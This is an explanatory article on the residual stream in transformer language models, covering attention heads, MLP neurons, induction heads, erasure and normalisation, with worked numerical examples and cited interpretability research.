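# The residual stream of transformer language models and how it represents text

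## From text to vectors: the parts of a transformer

A transformer language model takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. It keeps a long list of numbers for each word or word-piece of its input. The list starts as a record of that one piece. Each layer of the model then computes something from the list and adds the result back in, and the model makes its prediction from the final version. Researchers call this list the residual stream. In the standard design, whatever one layer passes on to a later one goes through the residual stream. Researchers therefore take many of their measurements there when they study the inside of a model, and often intervene there to change its behaviour without retraining it.

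### Vectors, directions and matrices

A vector is an ordered list of numbers, called coordinates. A vector with two coordinates can be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper. The arrow for (3, 4) goes three steps across and four steps up, so its length is 5 by the Pythagorean theorem. Vectors add coordinate by coordinate, so (3, 4) + (1, −2) = (4, 2). The same arithmetic works for vectors with thousands of coordinates, which we can't draw.

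The dot product of two vectors multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results, so (1, 2) · (3, 1) = 3 + 2 = 5. It is large when two long vectors point the same way, zero when they are perpendicular and negative when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by both lengths, so it depends only on the angle. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1.

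A direction is a vector of length 1, for example (0.6, 0.8). The dot product of any vector with a direction gives the vector's component along it, which is how far the vector extends in that direction. For (2, 1) the component is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and the projection of (2, 1) onto the direction is the vector 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). Much of the research on the residual stream is based on the idea that such a component can represent a property of the text, such as how strongly a passage is in French.

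A matrix is a table of numbers that turns one vector into another. Each coordinate of the result is the dot product of one row with the original vector, so the matrix with rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1) turns (2, 3, 4) into (2, 7). Machine-learning writers also call this a projection. A subspace is the set of all vectors that can be built by scaling and adding a few chosen directions. For example, the floor is a two-dimensional subspace of ordinary three-dimensional space. Two parts of a model can use perpendicular subspaces of the same vector without interfering with each other.

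### One pass through the model

Most models that generate text today are decoder-only transformers, in which the computation at each position uses only that position and earlier ones. The example will be Muse Glimmer 30B, an open-weight model from Meta, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. The figures come from Meta's report, *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026).

First a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while "untranslatable" might become three or four. Muse Glimmer's tokeniser has a vocabulary of 202,048 entries, built with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair.

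Next the model looks up each token in the embedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary entry. The row is the token's embedding, a vector of 6,656 numbers learned in training. The lookup doesn't depend on context, so "bank" gets the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. At this point some models, such as GPT-2, also add a vector for the token's position. Muse Glimmer adds word order later, inside attention.

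The vectors then pass through the layers (Muse Glimmer has 52). Each layer has an attention sublayer, which copies information from earlier positions into the current one, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) sublayer, which processes each position separately.

The unembedding matrix follows the last layer. It also has one row per vocabulary entry, and the dot product of a token's row with the final vector is that token's score, or logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. The model then either takes the most likely token or draws one at random according to these probabilities. It appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the process for the next one.

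The embedding and unembedding matrices of Muse Glimmer each hold 202,048 × 6,656 numbers, or about 1.34 billion, and the layers between them hold about 25 billion. Each token's vector has 6,656 coordinates. This number is the model's width, usually written d, though technical reports tend to call it the "hidden dimension". *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) describes retraining the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 model with width 768, 12 layers, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and a single matrix for both embedding and unembedding. Width does not grow in proportion to a model's total size. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a Chinese model of the same name with roughly thirty times as many parameters in its layers as Muse Glimmer, most of them in "expert" subnetworks, only a few of which process any given token. The model has 78 layers and a vocabulary of 154,880 tokens,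 but its width is 6,144, slightly less than Muse Glimmer's.

### The update and its unrolled sum

Take one position in the text and write x_0 for its embedding. Number the sublayers 0, 1, 2 and so on, counting attention and MLP separately, so that a model with L layers has 2L of them. Each sublayer then changes the vector by the same rule:

x_(l+1) = x_l + F_l(norm(x_l))

Here F_l is the computation that sublayer l performs, and norm rescales the vector to a standard length before F_l is applied. The formula omits that an attention sublayer also uses the vectors at earlier positions. The x_l term on the right-hand side is the important part, because it carries the old vector forward unchanged and the sublayer only adds to it.

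Substituting the rule into itself shows what accumulates. After one sublayer the vector is x_0 + F_0(norm(x_0)). After two it is x_0 + F_0(norm(x_0)) + F_1(norm(x_1)). At the end:

x_(2L) = x_0 + F_0(norm(x_0)) + F_1(norm(x_1)) + … + F_(2L−1)(norm(x_(2L−1)))

The final vector is the sum of the embedding and all sublayer outputs. In Muse Glimmer, this sum has 105 terms, one embedding and 104 sublayer outputs. Each sublayer computes its output from the sum of all earlier terms, so the terms are not independent.

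Since the unembedding is a matrix, and a matrix applied to a sum gives the sum of its results on the parts, the logits split up in the same way. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output as a total of separate contributions, one from the embedding, one from each attention head (the units that make up an attention sublayer) and one from each MLP. A toy model of width 2 shows how this works, if one leaves out the last normalisation. Let the embedding be (1, 0), the attention output (0, 1) and the MLP output (1, 1), so that the final vector is (2, 2). Let the vocabulary hold three tokens with these unembedding rows:

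| Token | Unembedding row | From embedding | From attention | From MLP | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 4% |
| cup | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 84% |
| rain | (0, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 11% |

The embedding alone would have favoured "tea". The two sublayers changed the prediction to "cup", and the table shows how much each contributed. In a real model, the final normalisation complicates this calculation because it rescales the whole sum before the unembedding.

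Each position has its own residual stream, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens has 1,000 streams, all going through the same layers. Only attention moves information between them. The streams all have the same width from the first layer to the last, because two vectors can only be added if they have the same number of coordinates.

The residual stream tends to grow as sublayers add their outputs to it, so engineers correct for this before training begins. If the outputs start out random and unrelated, their variances add, so the sum of the 24 outputs in the smallest GPT-2 would have 24 times the variance of one. The retraining in *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* uses the standard correction, which cancels this growth. It multiplies the initial weights of every matrix that writes to the stream by 1/√(2L), where L is the number of layers, or about 0.2 here.

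Some current models change the formula. According to Raschka's *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes*, Muse Glimmer normalises each sublayer's output as well as its input. The residual stream is still a sum, but each output is normalised before it is added. Several open-weight models from 2026 in Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* depart further by keeping four parallel streams per position instead of one.

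### Where skip connections came from

The unchanged x_l in the update is a skip connection, a path that carries a layer's input around the layer and adds it to the output. The idea is older than the transformer and comes from attempts to train deeper networks. LSTMs, recurrent networks from 1997, updated a memory cell by adding to it at each time step. In May 2015, Rupesh Srivastava, Klaus Greff and Jürgen Schmidhuber applied the same idea to ordinary layered networks. In their highway networks, a learned gate g, between 0 and 1, mixes the two paths, so the output is g times the layer's result plus (1 − g) times the layer's input.

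In December of that year, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) dropped the gate in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. They had found that extra layers made plain networks worse. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, a plain network with 34 layers misclassified 28.54% of the validation images, compared with 27.94% for one with 18 layers. The deeper network also did worse on its training images, which rules out overfitting. It could in principle have matched the shallower network by copying its layers and letting the additional ones pass their input through unchanged, but training did not find that solution. With skip connections, a layer only has to learn the difference between its input and the desired output, and it can pass its input through by outputting zero. This difference is the residual that gives these networks (ResNets) their name. Skip connections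 reduced the 34-layer network's error to 25.03% without adding parameters.

The usual explanation for this success is the vanishing gradient. Training adjusts each weight according to the gradient, a measure of how the error would respond to a small change, and in a deep plain network the gradient reaches the early layers only after a multiplication at every layer on the way. A follow-up by the same group, *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016), shows how the unrolled sum alters this. If E is the error, the gradient at an early vector x_l is

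∂E/∂x_l = ∂E/∂x_L × (1 + ∂(sum of the later F's)/∂x_l)

where x_L is a later vector. The 1 comes from the skip path, and it delivers the later gradient to the early layer in full, however small the weights in between. Scaling the skip path by a constant puts a product in place of the 1. With a factor of 0.5 at each of the 54 blocks of a 110-layer network, that product is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷. When He and colleagues trained such a network on small images, it failed to reach a usable error rate. Halving both paths gave 12.35% error and the best highway-style gate 8.70%, while the untouched skip path gave 6.61%.

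Vanishing gradients cannot fully explain why deep plain networks train badly, though. The plain networks of 2015 already used normalisation, and He and colleagues checked that their gradients had healthy sizes, yet the deeper ones still trained badly. They conjectured that these networks converge extremely slowly, but did not establish why. The gating results also suggest that the problem is training, not expressive power. A network that gates only its skip path can imitate a plain skip connection by keeping the gate open, but its training error was higher than with a plain skip connection.

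The original ResNet still applied a nonlinear function after each addition, so its stream was not an exact sum. The 2016 paper moved that function, together with normalisation, to the input of each block. This left the skip path clear, and a network of 1,001 layers became much easier to train and more accurate than one of the same depth in the original design. Transformers went through a similar change. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues' 2017 design put a skip connection around every sublayer but normalised after the addition, which rescales the entire stream at each step. GPT-2 instead normalises before each sublayer, which makes the unrolled sum hold. According to Ferrando and colleagues, modern models consistently use this placement.

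### Why "stream" and not "embedding"

Many papers call the vector at every depth an embedding or a hidden state. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt at the AI company Anthropic to reverse-engineer very small transformers. It argues for the term "residual stream" because that name draws attention to the additive structure, while "embedding" wrongly suggests that the vector describes the token at its own position.

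The simplest transformer that Elhage and colleagues consider has no layers. It looks up the current token's embedding and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to predict the next token. Because the prediction depends only on the current token, the most this model can learn is how often each token follows another, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Every larger transformer has the same direct path from embedding to unembedding. They observe that this path often seems to supply such word pairs when general grammatical rules don't cover them.

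Suppose a full-sized model is given the text "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of". It predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, where the embedding is that of "of", the same 6,656 numbers as in any other text. If the model predicts "Paris", information about the tower must have reached that vector from earlier positions through attention, the only part of the model that moves information between positions. Elhage and colleagues believed that whole subspaces of the stream are often devoted to information about other tokens. By the last layer, the word at a position may account for only a small part of what its vector holds.

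## How attention heads and MLP neurons read and write

An attention sublayer consists of several parallel attention heads, 12 in the smallest GPT-2. An MLP sublayer consists of thousands of neurons. Heads and neurons both read the residual stream by taking dot products with vectors that stay fixed after training, and write to it by adding a vector. A neuron reads only the stream at its own position, while a head also reads the streams at earlier positions. In the formulas below, x_i is the stream vector at position i after normalisation.

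### One attention head, step by step

A head has four weight matrices: W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. The matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V each turn a stream vector of width d into a much shorter vector, whose number of coordinates, d_h, is the head size. To update position i, the head goes through these steps:

1. It computes a query from the current position, q_i = W_Q x_i.
2. For every position j up to and including i, it computes a key k_j = W_K x_j and a value v_j = W_V x_j.
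3. It gives each position the score q_i · k_j / √d_h. The division is there because dot products tend to be larger when vectors have more coordinates.
4. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights A_ij, which are positive and add up to 1. The weights for all pairs of positions form the attention pattern.
5. The head averages the values with these weights, r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j, where Σ_j means the sum over all positions j.
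6. W_O turns r_i back into a vector of width d, and the head adds W_O r_i to the stream at position i.

Most descriptions and most code treat the last step differently. They stack the vectors r_i of all heads into one long vector and multiply it by a single large matrix. The result is the same. Cut the large matrix into blocks of columns, one block per head, and for two heads

W_O [r¹; r²] = W_O¹ r¹ + W_O² r²

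This holds because each output coordinate is the dot product of a row of the output matrix with the stacked vector, and that dot product can be split into a sum of dot products over the vector's parts. Elhage and colleagues use this identity to treat heads as independent units that each add their own output to the stream. Programmers prefer the stacked version because it runs faster.

The identity also holds for grouped-query attention, a common variant where several query heads share one set of keys and values. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) explains that each query head still has its own attention pattern and its own block of W_O, and that the head size need not equal d divided by the number of heads. Because the heads' outputs are added together, researchers can remove one head and leave the rest of its sublayer unchanged. The paper's experiments remove the head at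 every position at once, which also blocks any influence it has on the last position through earlier ones.

### Where to look and what to copy

The four matrices matter only in pairs. Leaving aside the division by √d_h, the score is (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j), which equals x_i · (W_Qᵀ W_K x_j), where ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. The product of two matrices is the single matrix that has the same effect as applying the right one and then the left one. Queries and keys therefore affect the model only through the product W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K. In the same way, the head's output is

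Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j, where W_OV = W_O W_V

Elhage and colleagues call these products the QK circuit and the OV circuit. The QK circuit determines which positions the head attends to, and the OV circuit determines what the head adds to the stream when it attends to a given position. Holding the recorded attention pattern fixed makes the head a linear function of the stream, and its output is then a weighted sum of transformed copies of other positions' vectors.

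W_OV is a d × d matrix, but it connects only two small subspaces. W_V has d_h rows, so the value contains d_h components of the stream, and directions perpendicular to those rows don't affect it. W_O has d_h columns, and anything the head writes is a combination of them. The head size d_h is often 64 or 128, while the stream has hundreds or thousands of coordinates, so two heads can easily write to subspaces that do not overlap. A later component that reads from only one of these subspaces is unaffected by the other head.

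Nothing in the steps above depends on how far apart two positions are, so the model needs another way to represent word order. GPT-2 adds position vectors to the stream, where any head or neuron can read them. Many current models instead use rotary position encoding, which groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the position. If one pair rotates by 10 degrees per position, it rotates by 70 degrees for a query at position 7 and 40 degrees for a key at position 4. Only the difference of 30 degrees affects their dot product, and it would be the same for positions 107 and 104. The QK circuit thus depends on the distance between two tokens. Rotary encoding does not rotate the values, so the encoding itself adds no information about position to the stream.

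### One MLP neuron

A neuron in GPT-2 has a read vector w_in and a write vector w_out, both of width d. It computes the dot product w_in · x, passes that number through a nonlinear function, multiplies w_out by the result and adds the product to the stream. The simplest such function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

Llama, Gemma and many other recent models use gated neurons, which have two read vectors. In the notation of Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, the neuron's activation is

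a = σ(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

and the neuron adds a × w_out to the stream. In the SwiGLU version, σ is the Swish function, Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)). It is close to z for large positive z and close to zero for large negative z, with a shallow dip below zero in between. If w_gate · x is 3 and w_in · x is −2, the activation is about 2.86 × (−2) = −5.7. A gated neuron can therefore subtract its write vector as well as add it.

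Two read vectors allow more precise detection than one. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, found that the two vectors are nearly perpendicular in most gated neurons, yet often respond to the same concept. They can do so because perpendicular vectors can both be similar to a third. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with (1, 1). In two dimensions, a neuron that reads (1, 0) twice responds strongly over half the plane, while a neuron that reads (1, 0) and (0, 1) has a strong positive activation only in the quarter around (1, 1). One neuron near the end of OLMo-7B, an open model, uses both read vectors to detect that "well" is a likely next word, and then makes it even more likely. Its largest activation in their sample was on the word "Oh". They picked such examples for their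 clarity, and many neurons are much harder to describe.

The output of the whole MLP sublayer is the sum over its neurons:

MLP(x) = Σ_u a_u w_out,u

Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. The smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 of these neurons per layer, four times the width of its residual stream.

Together with the sum over heads, this splits the prediction much more finely than the split by sublayer. Oskin's *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) trained a model with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 and counted each neuron, and each of the 64 coordinates of each head's r_i, as one component. That makes 12 × (3,072 + 768) = 46,080 components, each scaling one fixed write vector. Most of their contributions to the predicted token's logit cancelled. At the median, the contributions against the token added up to twenty times the net total. When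 components were ranked by signed contribution, the top 53 reached 90% of the net total, but when they were ranked by absolute size, it took 23,971 to reach 90% of the total absolute contribution.

Oskin also searched for small sets of components that reproduce a prediction when all other components at the last position are set to zero. The median set had eight components, while random sets of eight failed on all 115 predictions. The search used the known answer at every step, and the rest of the sequence ran as usual. The results show that a small set can be enough at the last position, but the model still needs many other components to prepare the information that the heads in that set copy.

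### An example by hand

This example uses the text "French capital", which has two tokens, and a stream of width 4. Coordinate 1 means "this token is French" and coordinate 2 means "this token is capital". Coordinate 3 will hold what an attention head copies, and coordinate 4 will mean "the next token is Paris". Real models rarely give a single coordinate such a clear meaning, but the arithmetic is the same. The example leaves out normalisation and uses ReLU instead of Swish.

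The model has one head of size 1 with these weights:

- W_Q = (0, 3, 0, 0)
- W_K = (3, 0, 0, 0)
- W_V = (1, 0, 0, 0)
- W_O, which has a single column, (0, 0, 1, 0)

The query at "capital" is 3. The keys are 3 for "French" and 0 for "capital", so the scores are 9 and 0. Softmax gives weights of 0.9999 and 0.0001, or roughly 1 and 0. The value of "French" is 1, and the head adds (0, 0, 1, 0) to the stream at "capital". At "French" the head can attend only to "French" itself, so it adds the same vector there.

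The MLP in the first layer has one neuron, A, with w_gate = (0, 1, 0, 0), w_in = (0, 0, 1, 0) and w_out = (0, 0, 0, 3). At "capital" its activation is 1 × 1 = 1, so it adds (0, 0, 0, 3). At "French" the gate is 0, so it adds nothing. The second layer has one neuron, B, and no attention head. B has the same read vectors as A, but its write vector is (0, 0, −1, 0), so it removes the copied value.

| After | Stream at "French" | Stream at "capital" |
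|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Head | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| Neuron A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 3) |
| Neuron B | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 3) |

The prediction after "capital" comes from the last vector in the right-hand column. The removal matters because the unembedding row for "French" also reads coordinate 3:

| Token | Unembedding row | Logit without B | Logit with B | Probability without B | Probability with B |
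|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (0, 0, 2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 27% | 5% |
| capital | (0, −1, 0, 0) | −1 | −1 | 1% | 2% |
| Paris | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 3 | 3 | 72% | 94% |

Neuron A needed the copied value to produce "Paris". After that, the value would only have made the model more likely to repeat "French".

### Virtual weights

Neuron A responded to the head because A's read vector and the head's write vector have a dot product of 1. The same calculation works for any two components, however many layers lie between them. Suppose an early neuron with activation a adds a × c to the stream, and a later neuron has the read vector w. The stream x that reaches the later neuron is a sum that includes a × c, so w · x includes the term a × (w · c). The number w · c acts like a direct connection between the two neurons. For all pairs of neurons in two layers, these numbers form the matrix W_in (later) ×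 W_out (earlier), which Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights. This matrix isn't stored in the model, but it can be computed from the parameters.

Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, used such products to find what neurons in the first layer of the smallest GPT-2 model respond to. Six heads in that layer spread their attention widely over the preceding text. Gibson multiplied token embeddings by these heads' OV matrices and then by each neuron's read vector to get how much each word in the preceding text adds to the neuron's input. For one neuron, words such as "colour", "favour" and "BBC" had large positive values and "color", "favor" and "Texas" had negative ones, so the neuron separates British from American English. The method found hundreds of context-sensitive neurons using only the weights and a single sample text, from which Gibson estimated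 the softmax totals.

Virtual weights describe what a later component would read if nothing changed the written vector on the way. In practice, normalisation rescales the vector, and other components can cancel it. In Oskin's model, about a dozen earlier components account for 90% of a typical neuron's input if we add contributions with their signs, but many thousands do if we add their absolute sizes. Most of the connections cancel one another, so a large virtual weight alone does not show that a connection matters.

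### Expanding a model into paths

For models without MLPs, the same multiplication can be carried all the way from the input tokens to the logits. Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion. Write e_i for the embedding of the token at position i and W_U for the unembedding, and ignore normalisation. A model with no layers has a single path:

logits = W_U e_i

With one attention layer, the final stream is e_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij W_OV^h e_j, where h numbers the heads. Multiplying by W_U gives

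logits = W_U e_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij W_U W_OV^h e_j

The first term is the direct path from the current token, and each other term is the path from one earlier token through one head. For each head h, W_U W_OV^h e_j gives the effect of source token j on every possible next token, and e_i · W_QK^h e_j gives the attention score for tokens i and j. Computing these for the whole vocabulary gives two tables per head. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each table has 2.5 billion entries, but each entry can be interpreted on its own.

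Elhage and colleagues interpreted one-layer models as collections of three-token patterns, each made up of an earlier source token, the current token and the next token. For example, if "Israel" appears earlier in the text and the current token is "K", then "nes" becomes more likely to come next, as in "Knesset". By one numerical test, 10 of the 12 heads in the model they examined copied, meaning that each raised the probability of the token it attended to.

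The formula also predicts a particular kind of mistake. The attention score depends on the source and current tokens, while the effect on the logits depends on the source and next tokens, so no table covers all three. If a single head makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues frequently found such errors in the weights.

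With two attention layers, the expansion also contains paths through a head in each layer, with the matrix W_U W_OV² W_OV¹. Each such pair of heads acts like one additional head. For example, if one head attends to the subject of a sentence and another to the previous clause, together they would fetch the subject of the previous clause. These pairs had little effect on predictions in the small two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues studied. The expansion cannot continue through an MLP, because applying its nonlinear function to a sum is not the same as applying it to each term and adding the results. One can still expand the input to a neuron and the effect of its output separately.

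### Induction heads

In that two-layer model, the second layer mainly used the first to determine where to attend. Suppose the name "Dursley" is split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and "D" appears again later in the text. The model should predict "urs". A first-layer head cannot find "urs" by looking for the token that followed the earlier "D", because its keys depend only on each token's own embedding and position, so the key at "urs" contains no information about the token before it.

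Two heads in successive layers solve the problem:

1. A first-layer head attends from each position to the one before. At "urs" it writes a transformed copy of the embedding of "D" into the stream.
2. A second-layer head computes its keys from the subspace in which that copy lies. At the second "D", its query matches the key at "urs", so it attends there.
3. The OV circuit of the second-layer head copies "urs" and raises its logit.

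Elhage and colleagues call the second-layer head an induction head. The communication between the layers appears in the attention score. If P is the OV matrix of the first-layer head, the stream at position j contains P e_(j−1), a transformed copy of the previous token. The score between positions i and j then contains the term

e_i · W_QK P e_(j−1)

The weights make this term large when the current token at i equals the token just before j. Elhage and colleagues found that the product W_QK P favours matching tokens. They also gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of ordinary language doesn't help, and the heads still attended to the token that had followed the current token's earlier occurrence.

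A software bug had distorted the original measure of which heads read from which, and the circuit is slightly more complicated than first reported. The corrected measure showed that two of the induction heads also read from a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens.

Larger models show signs of similar cooperation. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, subtracted the output of one layer of Llama 3.1 70B from the input of each later layer and measured how much the later layer's output changed at subsequent tokens. Only a few scattered pairs of layers showed strong effects, and the layers in some of these pairs were far apart. One would expect this pattern from mechanisms like induction heads, although the measurement does not identify the heads involved.

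### Erasure

Since sublayers only add to the stream, a vector stays in the sum until a component adds its negative. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues suggested that models need to remove vectors this way because so many components share the stream. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions 100 to 1, and the same number of neurons have yet to read from it.

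Elhage and colleagues found their evidence in the weights. Some neurons had read and write vectors with a strongly negative cosine similarity, like neuron B in the example. Some heads attended mainly to the current token and had OV matrices with large negative eigenvalues, which means the matrices multiply vectors in certain directions by a negative number. They called these observations hints. Weights alone don't show how often a component is active, and such components might remove information only in special cases.

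Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, showed that attention heads in a four-layer model read an earlier head's output and cancel most of it. They tracked the output b of one first-layer head through the stream x with the ratio x · b / |b|², which is 1 when b is fully present and 0 when nothing of it remains. The ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer and fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention sublayer, where six of the eight heads wrote in the direction opposite to b. When Janiak and colleagues removed b from the input from which these six heads compute their values, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so most of the cancellation depended on the heads reading b.

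The cancellation also made a standard method of analysis, splitting the logits by component, give a misleading result. In this analysis, the first-layer head seems to raise the logit for "bottom" after "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". But when Janiak and colleagues replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its apparent contribution did not change. Its output happened to align with "bottom" regardless of the text, and later heads removed most of it. The study covers one head in one small model.

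In *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023), Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis found a broader pattern in Meta's OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Some neurons fire only on one token or a few variants of it, and more than 80% of these suppress the token that triggers them. One neuron in the 66-billion-parameter model fires on "weather", raises "patterns" and "conditions" and lowers "weather" itself. This makes sense for a model that has to turn a record of the current token into a prediction of the next. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) reports similar results for GPT-2. Almost all the neurons that fire most often have write vectors nearly opposite to their read vectors, and most of them are in the first quarter of the layers. In the model that Oskin trained, the stream's alignment with the current token disappears within one layer. A vector written before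 the second layer keeps only about a tenth of its direction at the output.

The evidence is less clear for gated neurons. Gerstner and Schütze compared w_in and w_out in 12 models and found that their similarity is mostly positive in the early-middle layers and tends towards negative near the end, the reverse of the order in GPT-2. Yet Csordás and colleagues, who compared whole layer outputs with the stream in Llama 3.1 70B, found that most layers in the first half oppose the stream's existing content and most in the second half reinforce it. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, found the same order in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

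Both results can be correct because they measure different things. A layer's output includes attention, and it depends most on the neurons with the largest activations, which may not be typical of the layer. The sign of w_in · w_out also doesn't fully determine what a gated neuron does, since a slightly negative gate reverses its effect. Csordás and colleagues point out that if a layer erases one feature and writes another, a single cosine similarity for the whole layer cannot separate the two. An experiment that removes the suspected erasing neurons from a large gated model would be more informative than either comparison.

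The clearest case of erasure in large models is that of massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates of the stream at a few tokens. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that one or two blocks near the start of the network write these values, and one or a few blocks near the end cancel them by writing values of the same size with the opposite sign. In between, the values persist. *Which the Eye Fears* (2026) attributes this to the read weights of the later layers, which could write to these coordinates but barely read from them.

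## What normalisation does to length and direction

The worked examples so far left out normalisation. In a real model, each sublayer computes its output from norm(x), a rescaled copy of the stream vector x, and normalisation leaves x itself unchanged. The length of x therefore has little effect on what a sublayer computes, but the longer x is, the smaller the relative change when an output of a given size is added to it.

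### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

GPT-2 uses LayerNorm:

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / σ + β

Here μ is the mean of the coordinates of x, σ is their standard deviation, and ⊙ multiplies matching coordinates. The vectors γ and β are learned in training. Most current models use RMSNorm, which leaves out μ and β:

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ √d × x / |x|

where |x| is the length of x. Both versions also include a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

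Without the learned vectors, RMSNorm maps x = (7, 1, 7, 1), which has length 10, to (1.4, 0.2, 1.4, 0.2), which has length √4 = 2. It gives the same result for (14, 2, 14, 2) and any other positive multiple of x. So under RMSNorm, a sublayer's output depends on the directions of the streams it reads, not on their lengths.

Given the vector (7, 1, 7, 1), LayerNorm subtracts the mean, 4, to get (3, −3, 3, −3), then divides by the standard deviation, 3, to get (1, −1, 1, −1). The vector (12, 6, 12, 6) gives the same result, because adding 5 to every coordinate changes only the mean. LayerNorm therefore removes the stream's component along the direction (1, 1, …, 1)/√d as well as its length, so no sublayer can read anything stored along that direction.

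Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, point out that most of LayerNorm, including subtracting the mean and applying γ and β, can be merged into the weights of neighbouring layers. The division can't be merged because its divisor changes with every input and depends on all the coordinates at once.

### Why the stream gets longer

A write of length 10 perpendicular to the stream turns a stream of length 100 by about 5.7 degrees, the angle whose tangent is 10/100. It turns a stream of length 500 by only 1.1 degrees. A sublayer would have to write a perpendicular vector of length 50 to turn the longer stream by 5.7 degrees.

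In a pre-norm transformer, which normalises each sublayer's input, only a write that opposes the existing content can shorten the stream. Since the variances of unrelated writes add up, L writes of length 1 produce a stream of length about √L, or about 10 after 100 writes. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) notes that a later layer must then produce a vector of about the same length to overwrite the stream.

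In 2023 measurements of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the stream's length grew by about 4.5% per layer, or almost fivefold between layers 5 and 41. The attention weights that write to the stream grew at a similar rate. One conjecture is that models learn to overshadow old content because this is easier than erasing it, since erasure needs a vector of exactly the right size and the sublayers never receive the stream's length. In some models from the research group EleutherAI, however, the stream became shorter in the later layers.

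Csordás and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 70B the stream grows rapidly while the sublayer outputs grow more slowly. Relative to the stream, a layer's contribution is fairly steady in the first half of the model, drops sharply around the middle and rises again only in the last few layers. They suggest that weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, discourages the later layers from compensating with larger outputs. The 8B and 405B versions show the same drop. Relative contributions are steadier in Qwen 3, and in its 32B version the late layers contribute more than the early ones.

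Averages of stream length can mislead if they include the first token, where massive activations often occur. In GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues found that the length at that position rose from about 500 to 3,600 in a single layer. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) reports a 310-fold peak at layer 2 for the same position in Llama 3.1 8B.

### The Curse of Depth

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, argue that pre-norm makes late layers behave almost like the identity, the function that returns its input unchanged. The derivative of a layer's output with respect to its input is

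I + F′ × norm′

where I is the identity matrix, from the skip path. The second factor, norm′, shrinks in proportion to 1/|x|, because a small sideways change to a long vector barely alters its direction. If the stream keeps growing and F′ does not, only I remains.

Sun and colleagues prove that if activations and weights are independent and normally distributed, the variance of the stream grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth. If growth is exponential, the gradient across the whole network stays below a constant however many layers one adds, which they interpret as deep layers doing almost nothing. If growth is linear, the upper bound on the gradient keeps rising with depth. The theorem alone doesn't establish where real models lie between these extremes. Exponential growth is also less harmful if the layers' writes to the stream grow at the same rate, as they roughly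 do in GPT-2 XL.

The direct measurements are more persuasive for some models than for others. In Llama 2 7B, the derivatives of late layers are close to the identity matrix, and in Llama 2 13B, the stream hardly turns in the last third of the network. In Qwen3-8B, nearly half the layers turn the stream by less than 36 degrees (0.2 on a scale where 1 is 180 degrees), but 36 degrees is still a substantial turn.

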